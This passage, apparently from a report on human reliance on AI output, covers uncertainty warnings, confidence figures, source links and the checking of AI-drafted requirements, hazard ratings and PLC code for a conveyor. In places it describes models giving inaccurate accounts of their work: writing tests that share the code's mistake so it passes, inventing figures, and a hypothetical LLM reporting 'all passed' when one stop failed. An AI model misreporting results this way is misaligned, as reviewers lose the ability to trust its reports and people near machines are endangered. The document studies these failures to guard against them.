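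General distrust does more harm as models improve. Suppose people see 100 pieces of advice that conflict with their own view, and 90 are right. At the rates in the table, highlighting would lead them to reject about two more wrong answers and about 13 more right ones.

When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, none of the changes, including the reminder, clearly improved how they used the advice.

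### Standing warnings

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning as without it. In another, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims influenced them as much as before. Because a warning can make people doubt an answer without leading them to check it, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often merge.

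The reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment may have done better because it told people what to do. Participants had also just worked out their own answer, so they could compare the advice with it. They saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people would learn to ignore it.

Making a warning more prominent may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner. People's ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them did not differ significantly across these versions. This is weak evidence, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one. Some participants took disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said a disclaimer made them more confident in the information.

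A warning that appears on every answer also doesn't help users choose which answers to check. If a developer gets 50 answers a day, two of them wrong, and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes two and a half hours. A signal that varied with the chance of error could cut this to half an hour if it marked ten answers, including both wrong ones.

### Calibration

A confidence figure could provide that signal if it is well calibrated. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. If it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

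To score a model across all its answers, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |confidence − accuracy|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* the total. If the model also gives 100 answers at 50% confidence and 50 are right, that group has no gap, and the overall error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points.

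Besides being well calibrated, a model's confidence figures have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones if they are to help a user choose what to check. A model that attaches "70%" to every answer and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its figures don't help with that choice. A common measure of how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Figures assigned at random would score 50%.

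Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models with their readers on this measure. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. These probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right scored only 59% or 60%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that the models' text didn't convey. The study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also found that models of that period systematically failed to express their uncertainty.

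### "I'm not sure, but"

The simplest way to tell users about a model's limits is in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal expressions of uncertainty had a weaker effect.

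Steyvers and colleagues tested three ways of wording a model's confidence: "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". People's estimates of the model's accuracy followed the wording closely. The researchers then looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

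However, their final answers didn't improve. Most participants didn't know enough to do better than the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful is much more useful to someone who can look up the right one, as the payment developer can in the provider's documentation.

### Confidence figures

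People disagree about what a numerical confidence score means, even though a number looks more precise than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

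The researchers, several of whom worked at Meta, then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of each answer were wrong. Each group saw a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, a combination of these cues, or nothing extra.

People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence cue at 3.77 out of 5 and those with a low-confidence cue at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The researchers had assigned the cues without regard to whether the answers were right, so an uninformative cue affected ratings about as much as actual accuracy did. Both effects were small. The experiment gives stronger evidence that badly calibrated cues can mislead people than that well-calibrated ones can help them. Participants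 could only rate the answers, not act on them.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of cue no longer mattered. Trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The drop was larger if the chatbot had shown high confidence, so companies have some reason not to overstate a chatbot's confidence.

More detailed uncertainty figures haven't solved the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from an LLM. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web. The uncertainty figures came from the model.

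| | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One figure for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A figure for each step of reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| A figure for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Figures for each word made people agree with the model more often, and figures for each step made them open fewer links and search less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display seemed informative enough to replace outside checking, and note that models' estimates are often overconfident.

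Word-level figures are also limited because they measure how predictable a word was rather than whether it is correct. A model may give "starts" and "begins" similar probabilities, which doesn't matter, and give a wrong dose a high probability. For code, marking what is likely to need changing may be more useful. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers finished faster when a tool highlighted the code they were most likely to edit.

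### Why explanations persuade

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest gave only the answer and how certain it was. People got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones as the explanations got longer, scoring 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the barest.

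A model can argue fluently for a right or a wrong answer. For the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why each wrong answer was correct, and it did. Readers who don't know enough to check an explanation may judge it by its detail and polish, even when the answer is wrong. The same may happen with programming advice. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which LLM answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow often contained errors, yet users sometimes preferred them because they were well written.

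An explanation can still expose a mistake. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained such a contradiction, and contradictions are harder to notice in a long technical answer.

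### Source links

Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer eight yes-or-no-style questions each, with or without an explanation and three source links. They chose facts that most people get wrong, so people with neither aid agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The last two columns show the share of final answers that would be right, based on these results, if the model were right 50% or 90% of the time.

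| | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers right, 50% model | Final answers right, 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, the clearest improvement in how people used the output in these experiments. Sources alone work best for a model that is right only half the time, but adding an explanation helps more than it hurts when the model is right 90% of the time, assuming people's rates of agreement with right and wrong answers stay the same with a better model.

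People opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they had one, but opening links could still account for most of the effect. If 28% of people open a link and a little over a third of them change their minds, agreement falls by ten points, as much as it did for wrong answers without explanations.

The links in this experiment were real and relevant, which isn't always true of a model's citations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites evidence that people trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant, and that trust usually falls once they check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. A citation therefore helps people who open it but may mislead those who don't. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the relevant passage shown beside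 each claim, which would make checking quicker.

### General and specific warnings

A message about limits is most useful when it specifies what to check. For example, the repaired payment function creates one identifier per payment, but if a customer presses "pay" in two browser windows at once, two copies of the function may each find no existing identifier and create one. The provider would then treat the two requests as separate purchases.

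The team could attach either of these warnings to the function:

- "AI generated this code, and it may contain errors."
- "This code was not tested under concurrent access."

Concurrent access means two or more requests use the same data at once. A reviewer who reads the specific warning can send two payments for one order at the same moment and count the charges, which might take ten minutes. A reviewer who takes the general warning seriously has to reread everything, because it doesn't point to any particular test.

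The wording also has to suit the reader. A shop owner may not know what concurrent access is and can't run the test. With the warning "Customers who pay in two windows at once may be charged twice," the owner knows which complaints to take seriously.

The evidence for specific warnings is promising but limited. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read about where an AI system tends to fail found more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. This held for three kinds of task, none of which was programming. None of the experiments described here compared a general warning with a specific one on the same code, although this would be easy to do.

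Specific warnings can only cover known gaps, and nobody would have written one about lost replies before a reviewer thought of them. Readers may also take a short list of limits to mean that everything else works, so it helps to list what the tests covered. The team should take that list from the test records, because an agent's summary may be wrong.

### What companies tell their users

Warnings that a model can make mistakes and needs checking are "ubiquitous" on the major platforms, according to Villavicencio and colleagues. A company can write such a warning without knowing where its model fails, and never has to update it. This kind of message also has the weakest evidence that it changes how people use a model's output.

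System cards contain more information, such as the section on hallucinations in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Test results can help a company choose a model or decide how much review to plan for. They are much less useful to a developer with a pull request open, because an average error rate doesn't show which line to check.

A system card mostly describes the model on its own, but results in practice also depend on the user. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public consulted LLMs about ten medical cases. These participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources.

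The makers of coding tools give some practical advice, such as OpenAI's warning not to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety. This warning corrects a likely misunderstanding, but it would be more useful for a team to know which defects the automated reviewer tends to miss. If it caught 80% of missing permission checks and 30% of concurrency faults (invented figures), human reviewers could focus on concurrency.

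*Humanity's First Exam* shows that it is feasible to break down model results by kind of task. A user who knows that models often miscount objects in pictures can recount them. Each new model would need an updated breakdown.

Companies may hesitate to be this frank about a model's limits. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people rated the advice as less helpful under all three changes, including the reminder that improved their decisions on the logic questions. A company that judges its warnings by user satisfaction could remove warnings that improve users' decisions.

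### The cost of admitting AI use

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the person who discloses it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments with people in roles such as professors, analysts and designers. Those who disclosed AI use were trusted less than those who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required and however it was worded.

People have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, because disclosing it can reduce others' trust in them. The usual counterargument is that being found out is worse, and Schilke and Reimann's results support it. People were trusted less when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

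Whether that makes disclosure the better choice depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure lowers trust by *d* and exposure lowers it by *D*, disclosure loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is above *d*/*D*. For example, if disclosure lowers trust by 9 points and exposure lowers it by 30, a person who cares only about reputation does better to disclose when the chance of exposure is above 30%. Detectors are too unreliable to make exposure that likely for ordinary code, so self-interest alone may not be enough to motivate disclosure.

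People are more likely to discover undisclosed AI use when the work contains a visible mistake, such as the invented references in Deloitte's report. Those references probably did more damage than the firm's failure to disclose that it used AI, but an early disclosure might have led someone to check them.

The penalty may also depend on how common AI use is. In the experiments described earlier at a Chinese technology company and at Microsoft, reviewers who used AI themselves hardly penalised authors for using it. Where nearly everyone uses AI, developers would therefore face little penalty for disclosing that they used it.

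## How is AI output checked when the product is a physical system?

Engineers check AI-written code for a machine partly by running the machine or a simulation of it, because the code alone doesn't show physical behavior such as how long a belt takes to stop. In the cases below, models draft requirements, safety analyses and programs during development, and ordinary software controls the equipment.

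### Why machines are harder to check

In an invented example, a factory conveyor carries boxes between rollers that could crush a hand. A row of light beams, called a light curtain, covers the opening. When someone breaks a beam, a programmable logic controller (PLC) has to stop the belt. A PLC is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, in this case every 20 milliseconds. An engineer asks an LLM to help develop the stopping function. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a similar real arrangement, in which a light curtain guards the open side of a conveyor area and a Siemens safety PLC issues the stop.

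This program must also act on time to be correct, because a belt that stops half a second late can injure someone. The PLC could miss a hand that breaks a beam for only 10 ms between two readings, unless the curtain holds its signal for longer than that.

The program also depends on parts that get dirty, wear out or fail. If a wire breaks, the PLC may get the same reading it gets when the opening is clear. A replacement motor with a weaker brake takes longer to stop, even if the code hasn't changed.

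No single engineer is likely to know all of this. An electrical engineer knows what the signal does when a wire breaks, and a mechanical engineer knows how the brake behaves under load, but both may be unable to read the program.

Tests are also slow and expensive. Each one takes the line out of production, some faults would damage the machine, and nobody can test the curtain with a real hand. Engineers therefore test only a few cases on the real machine and need good reasons for choosing them.

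### Requirements

LLMs can turn a short description into pages of professional-looking requirements. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content was as good as the style. They took documents that a team of experts had written for a teaching case about an unmanned military ground vehicle, split them into about 50 short passages, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude write each passage from a prompt. They then compared the models' passages with the experts' using a text-similarity measure that runs from 0 (easy to tell apart) to 1 (identical in distribution).

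With general prompts, every model scored almost 0. Scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99 once the prompts also fixed the length of each answer. Most of the improvement therefore came from the length limit rather than better engineering.

The researchers then read the highest-scoring set, which came from Claude. It listed the cost of one vehicle as $383 million, while the experts' figure was $0.6 million. It listed the cost of owning the whole fleet as $25 million, less than its price for a single vehicle, while the experts' figure was $3.5 billion.

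Claude also specified details too early. The experts had written that the vehicle must comply with environmental laws and treaties. Claude instead required it to work from −20 to +60 degrees Celsius, without a source for either number. In more than half of 35 similar passages, it wrote firm requirements where the document called for a general statement of need. It also added features nobody had asked for.

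The study covers one vehicle and uses old models, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would make these mistakes. Its lesson about measurement still applies, because a measure of textual similarity can miss a wrong number from any model. Simple arithmetic would have caught the fleet that cost less than one vehicle.

The expert's main job at this stage is to ask where each number came from. For the conveyor, the LLM writes, "The belt shall stop within 500 ms of a broken beam." The engineer checks this with a formula that *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) uses for robots:

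*d* ≥ *v* × *T* + *c*.

Here *d* is the distance from the curtain to the rollers, *v* is the speed of a hand, *T* is the time from the beam being broken to a complete stop, and *c* is an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. If the curtain is 0.9 metres from the rollers, a hand moves at 2 metres per second and *c* is 0.1 metres, the longest safe stopping time is (0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.4 seconds, or 400 ms. With the model's 500 ms, the curtain would have to be 1.1 metres away, so the engineer changes the requirement to 400 ms.

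### Hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong, who could be hurt and how serious the risk is. Car makers rate each hazard for severity (S), exposure (E, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C, how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm). The ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", which requires no special safety measures. When all three ratings are at least 1, the level can be found by adding them. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything below 7 gives QM.

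Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazard cases from industrial car projects, all involving a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. The models nearly always identified the people at risk but were poor at rating the risk. The best score for the safety level was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally, and the best plain accuracy was 53%. By comparison, two engineers who independently reviewed the cases agreed about 90% of the time.

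In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C1, which adds up to 8, or level B. The model gave the same ratings for severity and exposure but rated controllability C3, which adds up to 10, or level D. It seems not to have accounted for the driver having room to stop.

That mistake would lead to unnecessary work. The opposite mistake could leave a dangerous fault without safety measures, and it became more common when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering. The share of level A, B and C hazards that they rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. The model with 53% accuracy was also writing out its reasoning first. QM is a common answer in the data, so a model that gives that rating more often can look more accurate while missing more of the dangerous cases.

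Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that rates hazards from a few facts, such as the difference in speed between two vehicles. It did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability, and better than 5 on the overall level.

They describe the models' accounts of the hazards as plausible, but even the best scored only 0.20 out of 1 for matching the experts' chain of events. Some of the low scoring may be unfair. In one published example, a model is faulted for leaving out a downhill slope that the accompanying scenario summary doesn't mention.

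These results suggest that experts should spend most of their time on controllability and on anything a model has rated QM. Software can confirm that a level follows from its ratings, but the ratings need other evidence, such as accident records or a trial of whether drivers can stop in 33 metres. A tool called LASAR gives a safety engineer proposed ratings and the reasons for them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that engineers found it useful in a small case study, which is weaker evidence than a count of correct ratings.

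For the conveyor, the LLM lists two hazards, a hand reaching in and the light curtain failing. The engineer adds one it missed, in which a cleaner walks through the curtain and stands behind it. The beams are then clear again, so the belt could start with the cleaner inside.

### Design models

A design model is a diagram or simulation that engineers make before they write code. Researchers have used LLMs to turn written requirements into a design model in Simulink, a program for designing control systems, and then into C code, according to *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025).

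The LLM's diagram for the conveyor has two states, running and stopped. The arrow from stopped back to running is labeled "beams clear". The engineer, thinking of the cleaner, changes the label to "beams clear and someone presses restart" and puts the button where a person can see the whole area behind the curtain. This correction takes a minute on a diagram and would take longer after someone had written and tested the code.

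The engineering company ABB tested this step on a larger scale in *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-5 read descriptions of industrial plants and drew control diagrams from ready-made blocks for sensors, valves and controllers. The test covered 65 sections from ten plant descriptions, which ABB's researchers had generated with an LLM and checked with experienced engineers. GPT-5 got 98.6% of the main connections and 168 of 173 alarm settings right. In the other five settings, it invented a value or left out one that the description gave. The block library supported some safety features poorly, and GPT-5 either made up its own logic for them or left them out.

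Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the tool saves 94% to 96% of the labour, but this leaves out the time needed to check whether the logic is correct. We can add that time back using their estimates.

| Minutes per section | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the diagram | 86 to 128 | 0 |
| Fixing obvious errors | – | 5 |
| Checking the logic | 43 | 43 |
| Total | 129 to 171 | 48 |

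The saving is then still 63% to 72%, but checking makes up about 90% of the remaining work, so any further saving would have to come mostly from checking. All of these times are estimates, because the researchers didn't time engineers at work.

The study also didn't run the diagrams in a simulated plant. ABB relies on blocks it has already tested, and its engineers simulate the finished logic and then carry out acceptance tests before a plant uses it.

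### Control code

The LLM now writes the stopping program in Structured Text, a common language for PLCs.

```
IF BeamBroken THEN
    BeltOn := FALSE;
ELSIF RestartPressed THEN
    BeltOn := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

This follows the corrected diagram, and a programmer might approve it. The electrical engineer asks what happens if the wire from the curtain breaks. The signal "BeamBroken" would then stay off even when someone reaches in, and the belt would keep running, so the engineer changes the first line.

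```
IF NOT ClearA OR NOT ClearB THEN
```

"ClearA" and "ClearB" are two separate signals that the curtain sends only while it is working and all its beams are unbroken. If a wire breaks, its signal disappears and the belt stops. A short circuit could hold one signal on, but the other would still stop the belt. The engineer also makes the PLC refuse to restart after the two signals have disagreed. Otherwise, the short circuit might go unnoticed until the second signal also failed.

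Engineers can check such rules with a formal verification tool like PLCverif, which the physics laboratory CERN developed and has used in production since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). A tool of this kind could search for any sequence of inputs that leaves the belt on while a curtain signal is off. It wouldn't show how long the belt takes to stop, because that depends on the brake.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI-written PLC programs work when they control a simulated plant. The benchmark has 100 tasks, run under 473 sets of conditions, such as a slow gripper or a different starting position. Each of six models wrote its programs in one attempt, without running them. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5.

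| Difficulty | What the program has to coordinate | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One basic function | 84% |
| Medium | Several functions in one job | 84% |
| Hard | Separate jobs that share equipment | 25% |

In one typical failure, a program commands a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, but still within its specification, the lift goes up and leaves the part behind. The commands are in the right order, so the mistake is easy to overlook in the code. The program should wait for a sensor to confirm the grip before raising the lift.

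A program can also complete its task unsafely. On the hard tasks that involve moving equipment into position, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of runs.

About 37% of GPT-5.5's runs failed or broke a safety rule even though the program had passed a first check. That check covered only the program's format and its connections to inputs and outputs, so a company that also compiles and tests its code should catch some of these failures earlier. Newer models, or agents that can run and revise their code, would probably do better. However, Kim and colleagues tried four published methods that add steps such as compiling or formal verification, and none improved the results consistently.

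Car software has stricter coding rules than most software. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for production code in C and C++, built by Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, a car technology company. The assistant has a separate "verify" command, so developers can run a check on any code instead of relying on the model to decide when a check is worthwhile.

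An automatic checker found 1.22 coding-pattern violations per function in the best model's C code, and 2.45 in production C code written by AUMOVIO's engineers. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the model writes safer code. The checker looks for familiar patterns, such as a line that confirms a value exists before the program uses it. The engineers often leave out that line because another part of the program already guarantees the value. Adding it everywhere improves the score, but uses scarce memory and makes the program's timing harder to analyse. In C++, where the rules depend more on the company's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest violations. Nobody tested whether the generated functions worked.

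Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. One said its output always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never. The company didn't record how much of the code the developers corrected before using it, which would have been more informative than their ratings.

### From simulation to the real machine

An LLM can draft test cases, but they may contain the same mistake as the code, as they did for the payment function. Kim and colleagues describe a program that had to hand a part to a receiver. The program wouldn't release the part until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm this only after the release, so nothing moved. The model had also written the conditions for checking the program, and they contained the same mistake, so the program passed. The simulated plant exposed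 the error because its behaviour didn't come from the model that wrote the program.

For the conveyor, the engineer takes the expected results from the requirements and the hazard list, not from the code. The program first controls a simulated belt. The engineer expects the curtain to take 20 ms to respond, the PLC up to 40 ms, the relay that cuts the power 20 ms, and the belt 250 ms to stop, for a total of up to 330 ms. The PLC may need two cycles because it can read its inputs just before a signal arrives.

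| Test | Required | Simulation | Real conveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a beam, belt empty | Stop within 400 ms | 330 ms | 340 ms |
| Break a beam, 60 kg on the belt | Stop within 400 ms | 330 ms | **430 ms** |
| Disconnect a signal wire | Stop | Stopped | Stopped |
| Clear the beams without pressing restart | Stay stopped | Stayed stopped | Stayed stopped |
| Clear the beams with the restart button jammed down | Stay stopped | **Started**; stayed stopped after a correction | Stayed stopped |

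The simulation shows that a jammed button would start the belt as soon as the beams cleared, because the program accepts a restart for as long as the button is down. The engineer changes the program to respond only at the moment someone presses the button.

The simulation can't show the slow stop because it leaves out the weight of the boxes. On the real conveyor, the engineer repeats the loaded stop 20 times with a test rod in place of a hand, and the longest takes 430 ms. Moving the curtain back to 1.1 metres raises the limit to (1.1 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 seconds, which is 70 ms more than the longest stop.

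Published evaluations often end before real-world testing. Kim and colleagues haven't compared their simulated plant with measurements from real equipment, and *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), which presents a method for writing safety-critical car software with LLMs, leaves real-world tests to future work. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes a tool that checks PLC code on a running controller before delivering it. The paper reports that development time within the company fell by 45% on average, but that figure doesn't measure how many faults engineers later found on the machines.

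### A railway's track data

Machines can also fail because of wrong data. Trains that use the European train control system (ETCS) rely on data about speed limits, slopes and the positions of balises, radio beacons on the track. In 2019, a French high-speed train passed through a junction near La Milesse at 165 km/h, although the limit was 100 km/h. Accident investigators recommended that the evaluation of ETCS data checks include testing and formal proof.

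CLEARSY, a French company that makes safety-critical software, uses Claude to help write checks on railway track data. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how Claude helped compile a catalogue of 147 rules from the ETCS specifications and then drafted rules in mathematical form. One rule says that two balises in the same group on one stretch of track must be at least 5 metres apart. A formal solver applies each rule to the track data and reports that the data pass, that they violate the rule (with an example), or that they contain nothing to check.

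Only 43 of the 147 rules can be checked from the track data alone. Checking the others requires steps such as decoding the balises' messages or simulating the train's computer. By the time of the paper, the project had put 22 of the 43 into mathematical form and added 60 rules based on engineering practice. The team tried the first 42 rules on track data with planted errors. Of these, 28 passed, seven had nothing to check, and seven reported violations, all of which matched planted errors. The solver reports the rules with nothing to check separately, so nobody can mistake them for passes.

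The solver can't check whether a rule matches the specification. Claude drafted some distance rules that were too broad, and in some rules it confused a position on one stretch of track with a position on the whole line. CLEARSY therefore has an engineer compare each rule with the clause it came from. Engineers also review seven other kinds of item, including the converted track data and any violation the solver reports, since a bad rule could have caused it.

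Lecomte and Germain give one example of a tool stopping a mistake. Claude wrote a test scenario in the correct format, but the company's train simulator refused to load it because the file lacked two checksums, codes that show whether a file is intact. This kept an invalid file out of the project, but it is little evidence that the simulator would refuse a file with valid checksums and a wrong speed limit. The amount of expert correction is not yet known, but CLEARSY plans to publish how many of Claude's drafts its reviewers accepted, reworked or rejected.

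### Updates

Six months later, the factory raises the belt's speed from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. Nobody changes the program, so there is no pull request to review. In the slowest loaded stop, the belt took 350 of the 430 ms. If the brake slows the belt at the same rate as before, that part grows to 350 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 560 ms, and the total becomes 640 ms, so the curtain is now too close to the rollers.

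An LLM could list the requirements and tests that depend on belt speed, if someone has recorded those connections. AUMOVIO's engineers cite requirement numbers in their code comments, and the assistant looks up the full text of each one. With a similar link from belt speed to stopping time, the factory would know to repeat the loaded test. The engineer should still look for connections missing from the list, and the evidence has to come from a new measurement on the conveyor.

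Changes to existing plants have been tested less than new designs. Koziolek and colleagues didn't test whether their tool can add new logic to a plant's existing logic, and every PLCWorld task requires a new program. Lecomte and Germain propose that the solver recheck only the rules a change affects.

### What to tell integrators and operators

An integrator, a company that combines machines into a production line, may connect a supplier's conveyor to a robot or change the conveyor's speed. It therefore needs to know which parts an AI model generated and under what conditions the supplier tested them.

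| Part | Origin | How engineers verified it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time, 500 ms | An engineer calculated it and discarded the model's figure | Measured the distance from curtain to rollers | Curtain at least 1.1 m away |
| Hazard list | A model drafted it; two engineers added to it | Discussed it in a review meeting; no independent tool | Covers operation and cleaning, not belt replacement |
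| Stopping program | A model generated it; an engineer rewrote the sensor inputs and restart condition | Simulation, then 20 loaded stops on the conveyor; longest 430 ms | Up to 60 kg at 0.5 m/s |
| Response to sensor faults | A model drafted the tests; an engineer set the expected results | Disconnected each wire on the conveyor | Short circuits tested only in simulation |

The third column matters most to the integrator because "verified" could otherwise mean anything from a quick reading to 20 measured stops. The last column shows which changes require a new test.

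The supplier should also keep the prompts, the model's version and the results of each check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis, and identifies several ways its records could mislead people. The tool might fail to log a request to the model, attribute two documents to different model versions without notifying anyone, or email a report that still has unresolved errors. A supplier can guard against the last of these by refusing to issue a record while any check is open.

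The person who runs the conveyor needs something much shorter, on the machine itself:

"An AI model drafted this conveyor's stopping program. An engineer corrected it and tested it on this machine with loads up to 60 kg at 0.5 m/s. With heavier loads or higher speeds, the belt may not stop in time. Do not move the light curtain. Before you press restart, check that nobody is behind the curtain."

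## What do safety standards and laws require?

Three kinds of rule could apply to the conveyor's development. Confusion often comes from applying a rule to something it doesn't cover.

| What the rule covers | In the conveyor example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that engineers use during development | The LLM that drafted the stopping program | Functional-safety standards |
| Products that reach customers | The conveyor | Product-safety law, and the EU's AI Act if the product contains AI |
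| Content that people see or hear | A generated text, picture or voice | Article 50 of the AI Act, and labelling laws in China and some US states |

The supplier might have to justify its use of the LLM in detail under a safety standard but have no obligations for the same LLM under the AI Act.

### When a tool needs its own evidence

Functional safety engineering aims to keep equipment safe when its parts or software fail. Its main standards are ISO 26262 for cars, DO-178C for aircraft software, EN 50716 for railways and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment. Regulators and customers often expect companies to follow them, although the standards aren't laws.

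Each standard has rules for tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular use. The rules focus on whether an error in the tool could enter the product, or hide a fault already there, without anyone noticing.

ISO 26262 rates software tools in two ways. Tool impact is whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one. Tool error detection is how confident the engineers are that they would prevent or catch such an error. If a malfunction could have either effect but confidence is high, the tool gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, and needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2, and low confidence gives TCL3. At those levels the company needs evidence about the tool itself, such as validation tests or an assessment of how its maker developed it.

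The rating belongs to a use of the tool, so one LLM can need no qualification for one job and strict qualification for another.

Suppose the LLM writes a program to stop the belt, but the program keeps the belt running when a signal wire breaks. The LLM saves the company time on drafting, but engineers must still verify the program as fully as they would a colleague's. They review it against the requirements, run tests that include a broken wire, and confirm that the tests have exercised all the code. If they can show that these steps would very probably expose the LLM's mistakes, the LLM needs no qualification.

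For reasons given in earlier sections, neither a single reader nor tests that the LLM wrote itself would justify high confidence. Qualifying the LLM would also be difficult, because validation tests normally show that a fixed version of a tool meets an exact specification. An LLM may answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developer may replace it within months. In practice, most of the effort therefore has to go into checking the output.

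Suppose engineers measure 20 loaded stops, an LLM reads the log and reports whether each stop met the 400 ms limit, and nobody else looks at the log. One stop took 430 ms, but the LLM writes "all passed". The LLM didn't cause the slow stop, but its false report lets the stop go unnoticed. The simplest remedy is to have a few lines of ordinary code compare each time with 400 ms and use the LLM only to write the summary. Engineers can test that code with 399, 400, 401 and a missing value.

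| | LLM drafts code, engineers verify all of it | LLM judges test results, nobody checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars (ISO 26262) | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3, strictest qualification |
| Aircraft (DO-178C and its tool standard, DO-330) | No qualification, because the company skips no verification | Qualification at level 4 or 5, where 1 is the strictest |
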